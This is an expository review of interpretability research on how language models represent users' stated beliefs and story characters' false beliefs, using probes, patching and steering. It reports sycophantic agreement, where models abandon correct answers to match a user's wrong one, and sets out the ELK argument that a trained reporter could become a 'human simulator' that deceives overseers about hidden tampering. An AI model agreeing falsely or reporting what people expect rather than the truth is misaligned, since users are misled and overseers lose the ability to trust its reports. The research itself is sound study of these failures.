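# How language models represent a conversation partner's stated beliefs

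## What it means to say a model represents a user's belief

A large language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. People who use chat assistants built on these models often state an opinion along with a question, and that opinion can change the answer. Researchers use the term sycophantic agreement for cases where a model agrees with a user's wrong answer even though it answers correctly when the user gives no opinion. Early studies measured this by counting changed answers. Newer studies examine the numbers a model computes on the way to its answer, to test whether some of them track what the user believes, whether these are distinct from the numbers that track the facts, and whether they cause the agreement.

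Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) give a typical case in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*. A model correctly answers a four-choice science question by picking (D), helium. When the researchers rerun the question with one added sentence, in which the user says "I believe the answer is (B)", the model picks (B), hydrogen.

The model might represent the correct answer, helium. It might also represent the user's belief that the answer is hydrogen, and it might represent which reply will please the user. Here the user's belief and the pleasing reply correspond to the same letter, so they are hard to tell apart, but they can differ. For example, a student who writes "I believe it's B, please catch my mistakes" believes B but would probably be happier if the model replied D.

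The switch to B could have several explanations. The model may have taken the user's word as evidence and changed what it represents as true. It may still represent helium as correct and represent the user as believing hydrogen, but output B anyway. Or B might have become more likely just because the letter appeared in the prompt, without the model attributing a belief to anyone. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) control for this last possibility with a sentence that names an option without endorsing it: "One of the listed options is B." They count only the shift beyond what this sentence causes as deference to a claim.

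It is sometimes reasonable for a model to treat the user's word as evidence. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, a 2026 paper, distinguishes unsupported yielding, where a model drops a correct answer after pushback that brings no new information, from rational updating, where it corrects a wrong answer after receiving relevant evidence. A bare "I believe it's B" doesn't fit neatly into either category. It contains no argument, but people who state an answer are right often enough that the statement is some evidence for B.

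### From words to an answer

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, use the prompt "New Orleans is in", after which a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability as the next word. To process a prompt, a model first cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads copy information from earlier token positions to later ones, and then a small neural network processes each position separately. Each layer adds its output to a running vector at each position, called the residual stream. Researchers call all these intermediate numbers activations.

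The next-token prediction depends only on the last layer's vector at the last position, so what the user wrote earlier can affect the answer only if attention heads carry information about it forward. In the helium example, information about "(B)" has to move from the user's sentence to the position where the model picks a letter, and experimenters can search for it along the way.

### The false-belief task

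Psychologists faced a similar problem with children and built a test for it in the 1980s. In the test, Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves the marble to a box. The child is asked where Sally will look for the marble when she comes back. A child who answers "in the box" has reported where the marble is, while answering "in the basket" requires keeping Sally's belief separate from reality. If Anne had left the marble alone, a child could answer correctly by reporting either Sally's belief or the marble's location, so the answer wouldn't show which one the child had used.

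Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) adapted the idea to look inside language models. In one of their stories, Noor, a barista, fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in only one of the story's two versions. The model reads the story followed by a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk". The researchers give the statement one label for whether it is true as far as Noor knows and another for whether it is true in the story. The two labels differ when Noor misses the swap.

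A user who wrongly believes the answer is hydrogen is in Noor's position. The important difference is that the user will read the model's reply, while Noor and everyone else in the coffee shop are characters in a text the model was given.

### What a probe can and cannot show

To test whether activations contain such a label, researchers train a linear probe. Zhu and colleagues use logistic regression, which estimates the probability that a statement is true from Noor's point of view, or from the story's, as

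ŷ = σ(x·w + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here x is the vector of activations, w is a vector of weights of the same length, b is a single offset, and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts w and b to minimise the cross-entropy loss, the average of −[y log ŷ + (1 − y) log(1 − ŷ)] over examples with known labels y. The language model stays fixed. The weights w define a direction in activation space, and if the labels mark statements as true or false, that direction is a candidate truth direction.

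If a probe is highly accurate on new examples, those activations contain the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract. But the model may not use that information, and the probe may have found a different property from the intended one. Herrmann and Levinstein give an example from their earlier work. Other researchers had trained probes to recognise true statements, with impressive accuracy, on data that contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, which showed that the probes had not found truth in general.

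Probes need controls because a vector has thousands of entries, and a probe with that many weights can fit almost any labelling of a small dataset. In a control task, researchers train the same probe on meaningless labels and compare its score with the score on the real labels. Chen and colleagues do this by shuffling the labels. Shuffling shows whether a probe could score well by memorising, but not whether it is using information in the vector other than the user's belief.

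A word-only baseline, which is a classifier given the text but none of the activations, addresses much of that problem. The two Noor stories differ only in whether the final sentence contains "sees" or "does not see", so a classifier can identify the false-belief version by detecting the word "not". The problem is worse with chat prompts. If the user writes "I believe the answer is (B)", a one-line text search recovers the user's belief perfectly, so a probe that does the same does not show that the model attributes a belief to anybody.

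A probe also cannot distinguish some quantities, however much data it is trained on. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, a 2026 paper, uses "belief state" to mean a probability distribution over the hidden states of a random process, but its controls also apply to studies of users' beliefs. The experiment compares probes for this distribution with the rival hypothesis that the model tracks only next-token probabilities. For one of the processes, each quantity is a linear function of the other, so no linear probe can distinguish them. Sycophancy experiments can have the same problem. Chen and colleagues analyse only questions on which the model adopts the user's wrong letter, so in the runs with an opinion, the letter the user believes is always the letter the model outputs. We could not tell which of the two a probe trained only on those runs had found.

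### Reading answers early, and changing activations

The logit lens needs no training. A model normally converts its vector into token scores once, after the last layer. The logit lens applies that conversion to the residual stream at a middle layer and shows which answer scores highest there. With four options, a probability near 0.25 for each means no answer has emerged yet. The lens misses anything that is not yet in the form of an answer. This limits its use here because Chen and colleagues, using a different method, found that the stated opinion reaches the last position several layers before an answer becomes visible.

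That method was activation patching. The researcher runs the question without the opinion, saves the activations at some layer, and inserts them at the same place in the run with the opinion. If the model goes back to helium, the replaced activations were helping to cause the switch. Let Δ be the score of D minus the score of B. The measure of recovery is then

(Δ after patching − Δ with opinion) / (Δ without opinion − Δ with opinion),

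which is 0 when the patch does nothing and 1 when it restores the original preference in full. If Δ is 4 without the opinion, −2 with it and 1 after patching, the patch has recovered half the difference.

Patching gives causal evidence about the difference between two runs, but the runs usually differ in more than one way. In the helium example, one run includes an opinion and also ends in a different answer letter. Chen and colleagues therefore add a third run with no opinion, swapping the labels so that helium is option B. The model again answers B, this time correctly. Components that matter in both comparisons probably help produce answers in general. Those that matter only when the user has stated an opinion are better candidates for carrying information about it.

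In steering, the researcher adds a vector to the model's activations and observes how its behaviour changes. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, build such a vector from 450 prompts in which a user with a short biography states an opinion and asks a two-option question. They run each prompt once with the letter that agrees with the user and once with the letter that disagrees, and the vector captures the difference in activations. They then check that it can both increase and decrease sycophancy. Success shows that the direction can change behaviour, but not that the model relies on it without steering, because a large enough vector may work through a mechanism the model never uses on its own.

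### When an internal state counts as a belief

Any study of how a model handles a user's belief must answer three questions: whether a probe can decode the belief from the activations, whether the belief is separate from what the model represents as true, and whether it causes the answer. A good probe with good controls answers only the first question. Testing for separation requires cases in which the belief is false, as in the Sally and Anne story, and testing for causation requires an intervention.

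Even then, "belief" may be too strong a word for what the researchers have found. The philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for using the word, and a representation can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree.

The first criterion is accuracy, which means the decoded state should mostly be right on questions where one would expect the model to be right, because true beliefs are supposed to explain why the model performs well. But test sets have to consist of settled facts, whose truth coincides with other properties, such as being what most Westerners believe. Coherence requires the state to survive rewording and respect logic, so a model that scores "Paris is in France" as true should score its negation as false. Uniformity requires one decoder to work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. The evidence Herrmann and Levinstein had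 in 2024 was somewhat against uniformity, since another team had found different truth directions for positive and negated statements about cities.

The last criterion is use, which means that the model must rely on the state in the way one relies on a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that recommends an umbrella on a rainy day because it will keep you dry. In their example, a researcher shifts the model's activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity. If the model recommends a newspaper instead, it was using the representation.

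Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) test the four criteria in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*. Large models did well on accuracy, and steering along the probe directions reliably changed their behavior, which is evidence that they meet the use criterion. Coherence was only moderate. Uniformity depended on the probes' training data, with diverse data producing truth directions that held across domains.

These criteria concern what the model itself represents as true, and they need adjusting for a belief that the model attributes to the user. Such a representation is accurate if it matches what the user believes, whether or not the belief is true. Use now involves two separate effects. Changing the representation should change the model's reply to "What do I think the answer is?", since that question asks about the user's belief. It may or may not also change the reply to "What is the answer?", and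 sycophantic agreement depends on whether it does. A model could represent the user's opinion accurately without that representation affecting its factual answers.

### The human simulator

The safety concern comes from how developers train assistants. They start with a base model, which has learned only to predict text, and train it on example answers and on human judgements of which reply is better. The people who supply these can be wrong, so this training can reward a model for giving the answer a human would believe instead of the true one.

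*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, gave the argument its best-known form. In its thought experiment, an AI system guards a diamond. The system predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan, and people pick the plan whose video looks good. Some plans look good because the camera has been hacked. The system must in some sense "know" about the hack to predict the video so well, so the designers train an additional component, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

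The reporter could learn to translate the system's knowledge into human terms, which Christiano and colleagues call the direct translator. It could instead become a human simulator, which predicts what a person would conclude from the same video and gives that answer. The two give identical answers on every training question that the human labellers get right, so those questions don't favour the translator. Where the labellers make a mistake, the simulator reproduces it and training favours the simulator. When a stronger system later finds a plan that involves tampering no human can see, the simulator wrongly reports that the diamond is safe. The Center's later *ELK prize results* illustrates the contrast with two worlds, one where the diamond is safe and one where it has been stolen. The simulator has to give the same answer in both because they look the same on camera.

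This is a worst-case argument. Christiano and colleagues describe a way training could fail but do not estimate how likely it is. The problem is still open, and Friedl et al. (2026) were working on a formal definition of it. Sycophantic agreement is a similar problem on a smaller scale than the human simulator, and researchers can study it now. It is easier to study because the user has stated the belief and the researcher knows the true answer. If models store the user's belief and the truth in separate places, researchers might be able to read the truth directly from the model even when its reply follows the user, but this would not work if agreement overwrites the model's representation of the truth.

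### How often models agree wrongly

Ethan Perez and colleagues reported the behaviour in 2022. They gave models a user's biography and view on politics, philosophy or language research, then asked which side the model took. According to Yao and colleagues' summary, large pretrained models already tended to agree with the user, and training on human feedback neither strengthened nor removed this tendency.

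Opinions can't be marked right or wrong, so agreeing with one is not clearly an error. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) instead tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta on questions with correct answers. When a user suggested a wrong answer but added "but I'm really not sure", accuracy fell by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Meta's Llama 2 and the smallest in GPT-4. When asked "Are you sure?" after an answer, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

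Sharma and colleagues also looked for a cause in human ratings of 15,000 pairs of replies from an Anthropic dataset. Agreement with the user's views was among the features that best predicted which reply people preferred. Later work suggests the effect is smaller and less consistent. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, graded the replies in three such datasets by how much they validated the user. In Anthropic's, people preferred the more validating reply in 35.5% of pairs and the less validating one in 24.9%. In a dataset built to capture diverse values, the two figures were nearly equal. Much of the preference for agreement also involved valid claims, where agreeing is appropriate.

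The final round of preference training does not seem to be the main source of sycophancy either. Yang and colleagues compared stages of training in three open models on three benchmarks, and preference training raised sycophancy in only 4 of the 9 comparisons. This weakens the claim that raters' taste for flattery fully explains sycophancy. It weakens the human-simulator argument less, because that argument applies to any training on answers that people supply or approve.

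Newer models still often agree with users' wrong beliefs. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a 2025 result in which statements like "I believe the answer is X" led models from seven families to agree with wrong beliefs 63.7% of the time on average, with a range from 46.6% to 95.1%. In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) put about 42,000 factual questions to 14 open-weight models. All 14 were less accurate when the user stated a wrong answer. The most damaging wording, "We think the answer is X", cut accuracy from 0.57 to 0.28. Larger models adopted wrong opinions less often.

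The closed models of 2026 differ widely in how much a user's opinion changes their verdicts. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven of them on moral dilemmas, comparing each reply with a control in which they had deleted the user's line. A fairly confident opposing opinion raised the rate of changed verdicts by 38.1 percentage points in GPT-5 mini, 25.5 in Claude Sonnet 5, and only 2.9 in Claude Sonnet 4.6, and it had no effect on Claude Opus 5. These shifts are not error rates, because the dilemmas have no agreed answer. Huang and Zhang also tried pushback that disputed the verdict without asserting the opposite one. How far a model moved under a stated opinion was almost unrelated to how far it moved under pushback, with an average rank correlation of −0.01.

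## Probes that read a story character's false belief

In a story, the experimenter decides what happened and what each character saw, so every statement can be labeled true or false from each point of view. Zhu and colleagues began this line of work with such stories in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*. They asked whether a model computes a character's view separately from the facts of the story, and whether changing that computation changes the model's answers.

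### The stories

The story of Noor and her oat milk comes from BigToM, a benchmark of 5,000 questions that Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues introduced in *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models* (2023). In their causal template, a protagonist wants something, acts on it and forms a belief. Then an event changes the world, and the protagonist either notices the change or misses it. GPT-4 wrote one sentence for each part of the template, and the researchers joined the sentences into stories, making 25 versions from each of 200 filled-in templates. Some versions replace the event with one that changes nothing, such as a musician starting to play while Noor makes the latte.

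The benchmark has three main tasks. Forward belief asks what Noor believes, given what she saw. Forward action asks what she will do next, which requires working out her belief on the way:

P(action | percept, desire) = Σ P(action | desire, belief) · P(belief | percept),

where the sum runs over the beliefs she might hold. Backward belief describes what Noor did and asks what she must have believed. It is the hardest task, because the story no longer says what she saw.

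Each question has two options, so guessing gets half of them right. On forward-belief questions where the character's belief was false, GPT-4 scored 98% in 2023, and Mistral-7B-Instruct, a post-trained open model with seven billion parameters, scored 33%. Mistral did worse than guessing because it usually answered with what was really in the pitcher.

### Reading two views from the attention heads

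Zhu and colleagues worked mainly with Mistral. They gave it a story followed by one statement about the pitcher, with no question or instruction, and recorded the output of every attention head at the last token. They then trained two linear probes on each head, one for the view of Noor, the "protagonist", and one for the view of an all-seeing "oracle".

| Does Noor see the swap? | The pitcher contains... | True for Noor | True for the oracle |
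|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | almond milk | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | oat milk | No | No |
| No | almond milk | No | Yes |
| No | oat milk | Yes | No |

Probes on many heads outside the earliest layers decoded the oracle's view, and the best averaged 97.8% accuracy over 100 random splits of the data. For Noor's view, most heads did no better than chance, but a small group in the middle layers exceeded 80% in the main analysis. Averaged over 100 splits, the best head reached 78.3%, and the top ten, all in layer 10, reached at least 76.5%.

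Chance is 50%, but 75% is a more informative threshold, and Zhu and colleagues used it in their significance tests. Noor's label depends on whether the statement describes the world before or after the swap and whether she saw the swap. Neither fact alone predicts the label. If a head's output contained only these two facts, as separate numbers, a weighted sum of them could get at most three of the four rows in the table right. A linear probe that beats 75% therefore suggests that the model has already combined the facts, as it must to work out Noor's view. The best heads exceeded 75% by about three percentage points, a statistically reliable margin but weak evidence that the model represents her belief.

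Zhu and colleagues also trained a probe to recognise both views at once. It computes

ŷ = softmax(xW + b),

where x is the head's output, W has one column of weights for each row of the table, and softmax turns the four resulting scores into probabilities that sum to 1. Guessing would give 25%, and the best heads reached about 79%. Zhu and colleagues conclude that single heads encode both views jointly, including whether Noor and the oracle agree.

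This test is easier than it looks because each of the four classes is a different pairing of statement and version. A head that represented the statement and the version separately would let the four-way probe score 100%. The probe for Noor's view alone is better evidence that the model infers what she believes.

### Steering the answer

To find out whether these directions affect behaviour, Zhu and colleagues picked the heads with the most accurate probes, 16 of them in Mistral. While the model wrote its answer, they changed each head's output h to

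h + ασθ,

where θ is the chosen direction, σ is how much the head's activations normally vary along it, and α sets the strength. They ran the same test on a second model, DeepSeek-7B-Chat. The table gives accuracy on forward belief, and "both" is the share of stories for which the model answered both versions correctly.

| Direction added | Mistral: true belief | Mistral: false belief | Mistral: both | DeepSeek: true belief | DeepSeek: false belief | DeepSeek: both |
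|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Random | 0.97 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Towards "true for Noor" | 0.96 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Away from "true for the oracle" | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Towards "true for Noor, false for the oracle" | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.38 |

The last direction raised Mistral's accuracy on false beliefs from 0.33 to 0.66 but lowered its accuracy on true beliefs from 0.95 to 0.85, partly because more answers were in an invalid format. Random directions had almost no effect, so simply disturbing the heads does not explain the change.

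The "both" column is the most informative because a model whose answers didn't depend on what Noor saw would answer both versions the same way and score 0, however strong the steering. Mistral's score rose from 0.31 to 0.58, so it was distinguishing the two versions more often. DeepSeek's score barely changed and ended below its score with a random direction. For DeepSeek, steering mostly replaced errors on false beliefs with errors on true ones.

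Steering Mistral along the "true for Noor" direction had no useful effect, even though her belief can be decoded from that direction. A direction that decodes an attributed belief therefore does not necessarily control the model's answer. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a stronger oracle signal overpowers the "true for Noor" signal.

Steering may also have improved Mistral's score partly by helping it match letters to answers. It corrected 33 of 100 false-belief answers, but in at least three of those 33, the unsteered model had already written the right belief next to the wrong letter. In one story, a cat crushes a chef's tomatoes while he is away. The model chose the letter for the option that he believes they are crushed, then wrote that he believes they are ripe.

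Steering with the directions found on forward belief also improved false-belief accuracy on the other tasks, but by less. Mistral's accuracy on false beliefs rose from 0.30 to 0.40 on forward action and from 0.22 to 0.38 on backward belief, although its true-belief accuracy on backward belief fell from 0.91 to 0.73. DeepSeek's false-belief accuracy rose nine points on forward action and seven on backward belief, but its "both" score on backward belief did not improve. On ToMi, an older benchmark with a different story format, steering raised Mistral's false-belief accuracy from 63.8% to 71.0%. Mistral's score on a general knowledge test stayed the same.

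In *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) later applied the same design to models that take video as well as text. They too found attention heads that separate a character's view from that of an all-seeing observer, and they improved the models' answers by steering those heads.

Without steering, Mistral contains some information about Noor's view but usually answers from the facts. Sycophantic agreement is the opposite error, because the model follows the person's belief over the facts. Probing and steering don't explain how the model retrieves Noor's belief about the oat milk when it answers, but later causal experiments trace that step to a "lookback" mechanism.

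### Model size, training and wording

Zhu and colleagues tested two post-trained models of the same size. In *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) repeated the probing on twelve models, but read the residual stream at the last token instead of single attention heads. Six were Meta's Llama-2 models, with a base and a chat version at each of three sizes (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters). The other six were Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, one of them post-trained.

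The oracle's view appeared within the first few layers, and probe accuracy for it soon approached 100%. Even in the smallest Pythia, accuracy reached 95%. The protagonist's view emerged only in the intermediate layers, and probe accuracy for it grew with model size. It reached about 80% in the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 base model, but only about 60% in the largest Pythia, which was trained on roughly a seventh as much text.

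Post-training helped smaller models most. At each Llama-2 model's best layer, it added 20.0 points at 7 billion parameters, 11.2 at 13 billion and 5.0 at 70 billion. Pythia also improved a good deal after post-training on example answers alone, without human preference ratings, so this kind of training can be enough to make a character's belief easier to decode.

In the early layers, probes for the protagonist's view scored below 50%. Bortoletto and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, because stopping the training after fewer than ten steps brought the scores in one Llama-2 model back to chance. When they reproduced Zhu and colleagues' earlier study, they saw the same pattern and found that the study's code had recorded every below-chance score as 50%. This does not affect the results for the successful heads, but it hid how far the unsuccessful ones fell below chance.

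Probes trained on shuffled labels performed at chance, and probes trained on activations compressed to far fewer dimensions kept most of their accuracy. These two controls make memorisation an unlikely explanation for the Llama-2 scores. Pythia's scores were too low for the comparison to be very informative.

Neither control accounts for the wording of the statements. The event happens in all the true-belief and false-belief stories, so the statement that describes the changed world is always true for the oracle. That statement often sounds like bad news. In the stories Zhu and colleagues print, a monkey has eaten the mangoes, a wave has damaged the coral and an oyster turns out to be empty. A classifier might therefore predict the oracle label well from the statement alone. This could explain how a model with 70 million parameters reaches 95%.

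*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how badly a probe can mislead when its training data doesn't separate the truth from the expected answer. In one experiment, a model learned to report a secret bit truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. A probe trained only on the ally cases, where the true bit and the expected answer always match, ranked the rival cases almost perfectly backwards, scoring 0.006 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. A probe trained on both kinds of case, with about twice as many examples, scored 1.000.

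BigToM contains stories that could separate the two labels. When a musician starts playing and nobody touches the milk, the oracle label for "oat milk" stays true. Testing the oracle probe on these stories would show whether its output depends on the story or on the tone of the statement. This shortcut is less likely to work for Noor's label, because the same statement can be true or false depending on what she saw.

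Bortoletto and colleagues also varied the prompt in four ways. Three of the changes generally lowered accuracy for the protagonist's view: specifying that the statement refers to the end of the story, adding ten random tokens, and adding an irrelevant statement from another story. They had expected the first to help. Accuracy for the oracle's view hardly fell, and the irrelevant statement only reduced it to about 95%.

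Telling the model what the protagonist first believed raised probe accuracy. This is the closest of the four to a user stating a belief, and the result suggests that stated beliefs are easier to decode than implied ones. But the probe may only be detecting the added sentence.

Finally, they tried a simpler kind of steering. For each layer, they averaged the difference in activations between stories with a positive completion and the same stories with a negative one, then added that average to the layer's activations while the model answered. With this steering, the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model answered both versions correctly for 91% of stories on forward belief, up from 47%. Zhu and colleagues' method raised the share only to 59%.

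The new vectors also improved every model's accuracy on control stories in which nothing changes. Bortoletto and colleagues take this as a sign that steering does no harm. But the same improvement would appear if the vectors partly made the models better at choosing correct answers in general, so the gains may not come only from taking the character's perspective.

### Is the oracle's view the model's own belief?

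Zhu and colleagues describe the oracle probe as reading the model's own belief, and Bortoletto and colleagues also call the oracle's view "self". *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still cites the probes as evidence that models can tell another's belief from their own.

The experiments do not support this step. The oracle label records what is true in the story. A reader of *Treasure Island* can keep track of where the treasure is without believing that it exists. Similarly, a model may represent that the pitcher in the story contains almond milk without having a belief about any real pitcher.

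In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) tested truth probes that researchers had described as reading a model's beliefs. They gave models one claim followed by a related one. For example, a prompt says that "Four children are playing in some water" is a correct or incorrect description of a picture the model cannot see, then claims that the children are wet.

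When one claim in a text bears on a second, a model could judge the second by taking the first as the text presents it, or by using its own estimate of whether the first is true. Schouten and colleagues found that the outputs of probes trained to find truth generally depended on the preceding text, and that irrelevant text often changed them too. The output of such a probe may therefore partly reflect what follows from the prompt.

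*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) distinguishes being faithful to a given text from being factually correct, since a model can faithfully follow a false text. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) adds that truth probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief.

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for belief. The oracle probes clearly meet only one, accuracy, and only within stories of this kind. A better test would use stories that contradict what the model learned in training. For example, a story could be set in a world where Paris is the capital of Spain. The statement "Paris is the capital of Spain" would then be true in the story but false according to the model's general knowledge, so a probe could not match both.

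Noor's view and the facts of her story both come from the prompt, so the probes offer evidence that a model can keep two views from one text apart. They do not test whether it keeps a view it has just read apart from what it already knows. This gap matters for sycophancy because when a user wrongly says that the answer is hydrogen, the user's belief is in the prompt, but the correct answer, helium, has to come from what the model learned in training.

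Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, separates the model's own view from an all-seeing one by making the model a player with limited knowledge. In a text-based game, characters move objects between containers and enter and leave a room. One character will have to name what a container holds, and a correct answer earns that character's team a point. The model can tell someone what it knows or ask someone, with a half-point penalty for either, or it can pass without penalty.

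Ackerman tested 28 models. Without written reasoning, recent models matched the human participants at judging whether a teammate needed to be told something. But when the models themselves had left the room and might have missed a change, none did notably better than chance at deciding whether to ask. With written reasoning, the best models were nearly perfect at both. The study measured behaviour, not activations, but it shows that a model can track what others know and still fail to apply the same logic to itself.

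### How much word statistics explain

A model might also pass false-belief tests by picking up regularities in how people write. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, measured how far learning from text goes on this task, using 41 open-weight models. In one of their stories, David stores wine in the garage. While he is out, Marta moves it to the fridge. The passage ends "David thinks the wine is in the", and the measure is

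log P(garage) − log P(fridge),

which is positive when the model favours the original location. In the matching version, David is present when Marta moves the wine. There are 192 such passages, which also vary the order in which the story mentions the two places.

In 14 of the 41 models, the measure shifted reliably with what the character knew, always in the right direction. Accuracy averaged 56.4% across models and reached 74.5% in the best ones, compared with 82.7% for people. It rose by about eight points with each tenfold increase in parameters. Trott and colleagues then used each model's scores to predict people's answers. For every model, adding whether the character had seen the move improved the prediction, so the model's word probabilities did not fully account for how the character's knowledge affected people's answers.

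This is a limit on what these particular models learned from text, and it may not hold for stronger models. The sample left out closed models, and the recent models Ackerman tested matched people at tracking what others know, though on a different task. The study also doesn't show that the successful models relied on shallow cues. A model trained to predict text may learn to represent characters' beliefs because doing so improves its predictions.

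Both models and people favoured the original, outdated location more when the passage ended with "thinks" than when it ended with "looks for". The size of this effect in people was almost exactly in the middle of the models' range. Trott and colleagues suggest that saying someone "thinks" something hints that it is false. This hint improves scores on false-belief passages but lowers them on true-belief ones, so a high score on false-belief passages alone can overstate how well a model tracks what a character knows.

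The verb "think" also appears when a user writes "I think the answer is B", so studies that probe for a user's own belief have to separate the effect of the word from the effect of the belief.

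## How a model looks up what a character believes

In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) proposed an account of how a model answers questions about what a character in a story believes. They tested its steps with activation patching, using much simpler stories than Noor's and mainly Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an 80-layer post-trained model from Meta. They found that the model tags the people and things in a story by their order of appearance, then uses these tags to find the answer to a question.

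### Two characters, two containers

Patching requires pairs of stories that differ in one controlled respect, and BigToM stories are hard to edit that way. For example, one story involves a flood and a gate that releases the water, and the rest of the story stops making sense if the gate stays closed. Prakash and colleagues therefore wrote CausalToM, a set of templated stories whose names, objects and contents can each be changed separately.

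In one story, Bob and Carla work in a busy restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model has to say what one of them believes a container holds. Under the prompt's rules, characters form beliefs only about actions they perform or observe, and the model should answer "unknown" when a character has no belief about the container. Bob believes the bottle contains beer, but the correct answer to what he believes the cup contains is "unknown". In versions with an added sentence stating that Bob can observe Carla's actions, he believes the cup contains coffee.

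Llama-3-70B-Instruct answered 95% of questions correctly without the visibility sentences and 92% with them. Many smaller models did much worse. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, scored 72% without them and 31% with them. With visibility sentences, Qwen2.5-14B scored 43% as a base model and 91% after post-training, though some of that gain may come from following the prompt's rules better. Prakash and colleagues studied three models that scored above 80% in both settings, and patched only stories that the model answered correctly. Their results therefore describe only how a model succeeds at this task.

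### How a lookback works

The proposed mechanism depends on how attention heads choose where to look. A head forms a query vector at the current token and a key vector at each earlier token. The weight that token t gives to an earlier token s is proportional to

exp(q_t · k_s / √d), where q_t = W_Q r_t and k_s = W_K r_s.

Here r is the residual stream at each token, W_Q and W_K are matrices fixed after training, and d is the number of entries in each query or key vector. The better a token's key matches the query, the more information the head copies from that token.

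Prakash and colleagues use the term "lookback" for a mechanism in which the model copies one tag to two places. The first copy, the address, sits at an earlier token next to information that may be used later, called the payload. The second copy, the pointer, goes to a later token where that information is used. The pointer produces a query that matches the address's key, so a head at the later token attends to the earlier one and copies the payload forward. This is like a numbered cloakroom ticket, where one half stays on the coat and the guest uses the other half to get the coat back.

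Prakash and colleagues suggest a reason training would produce this arrangement. A model processes the story before the question, so it can't yet determine which facts the answer will require. If it leaves tagged information in place, it doesn't have to prepare an answer to every possible question.

The tags in these stories are ordering IDs, which record whether something is the first or second of its kind. Bob is the first character, the bottle is the first object and beer is the first drink. Carla, the cup and coffee are all second. When asked what Carla believes the cup contains, the model answers with two lookbacks.

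The model uses the binding lookback to identify which drink the question is about. While processing the story, it copies the ordering IDs of Carla and the cup to the token "coffee", where they form the address. The payload at that token is the drink's ID, "second drink". When the question names Carla and the cup, the model copies their IDs to the last token of the prompt, the colon after "Answer". These copies form a pointer that matches the address at "coffee", which lets the model retrieve "second drink".

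The answer lookback then uses the ID "second drink" as its pointer. This pointer matches the same ID at "coffee", and the model retrieves the payload, which is the word "coffee".

### Patching produces a third answer

This account predicts that the last token should hold only "second drink" before the answer lookback, and that the word "coffee" should arrive later. To test this, Prakash and colleagues used a second story in which Carla and her cup come first and both drinks are new. Carla's cup contains tea, so the correct answer to the same question is "tea", the first drink in that story. The researchers copied the vector at the last token of this run to the same place in the original run.

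If the vector inserted from the second story contains the word "tea", the model should answer "tea". It did so in all 80 pairs when the patch came after layer 56. If the vector contains only "first drink", the model should look up the first drink in its own story and answer "beer", which it did consistently when the patch came between layers 34 and 52. "Beer" was not the answer in either run before patching, and it didn't appear in the second story, so the patch can't have carried the word across and the model must have found it in its own story.

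The patch shows that changing the "first drink" or "second drink" information changes the model's answer in the way the account predicts. A probe could not have shown this, because even if it decoded that information perfectly at layer 40, the model might not use it, as with the "true for Noor" direction. The inserted vector also comes from an ordinary run of the same model, so the result is less open to the objection that a large artificial vector forced the answer.

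A weakness of the test is that the original story contains only two drinks, so a patch that only stopped the model from outputting "coffee" might also lead it to output "beer". Further tests make that explanation less likely.

| What the patch changes | New answer instead of "coffee" | Layers with the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering IDs at the names and containers, with the drink tokens held fixed | beer | 20–34 |
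| Addresses and payloads at the drink tokens | beer | 33–38 |
| Pointer at the last token | beer | 34–52 |
| Payload at the last token | tea | after 56 |

For the second row, the researchers reversed the order of the two story sentences and changed nothing else. They then replaced the vector at "beer" in the original run with the vector at "beer" from the reversed story, where it comes second, and did the same for "coffee". This changed the information about the words' order but not the words themselves, so Carla's pointer now matched the address at "beer".

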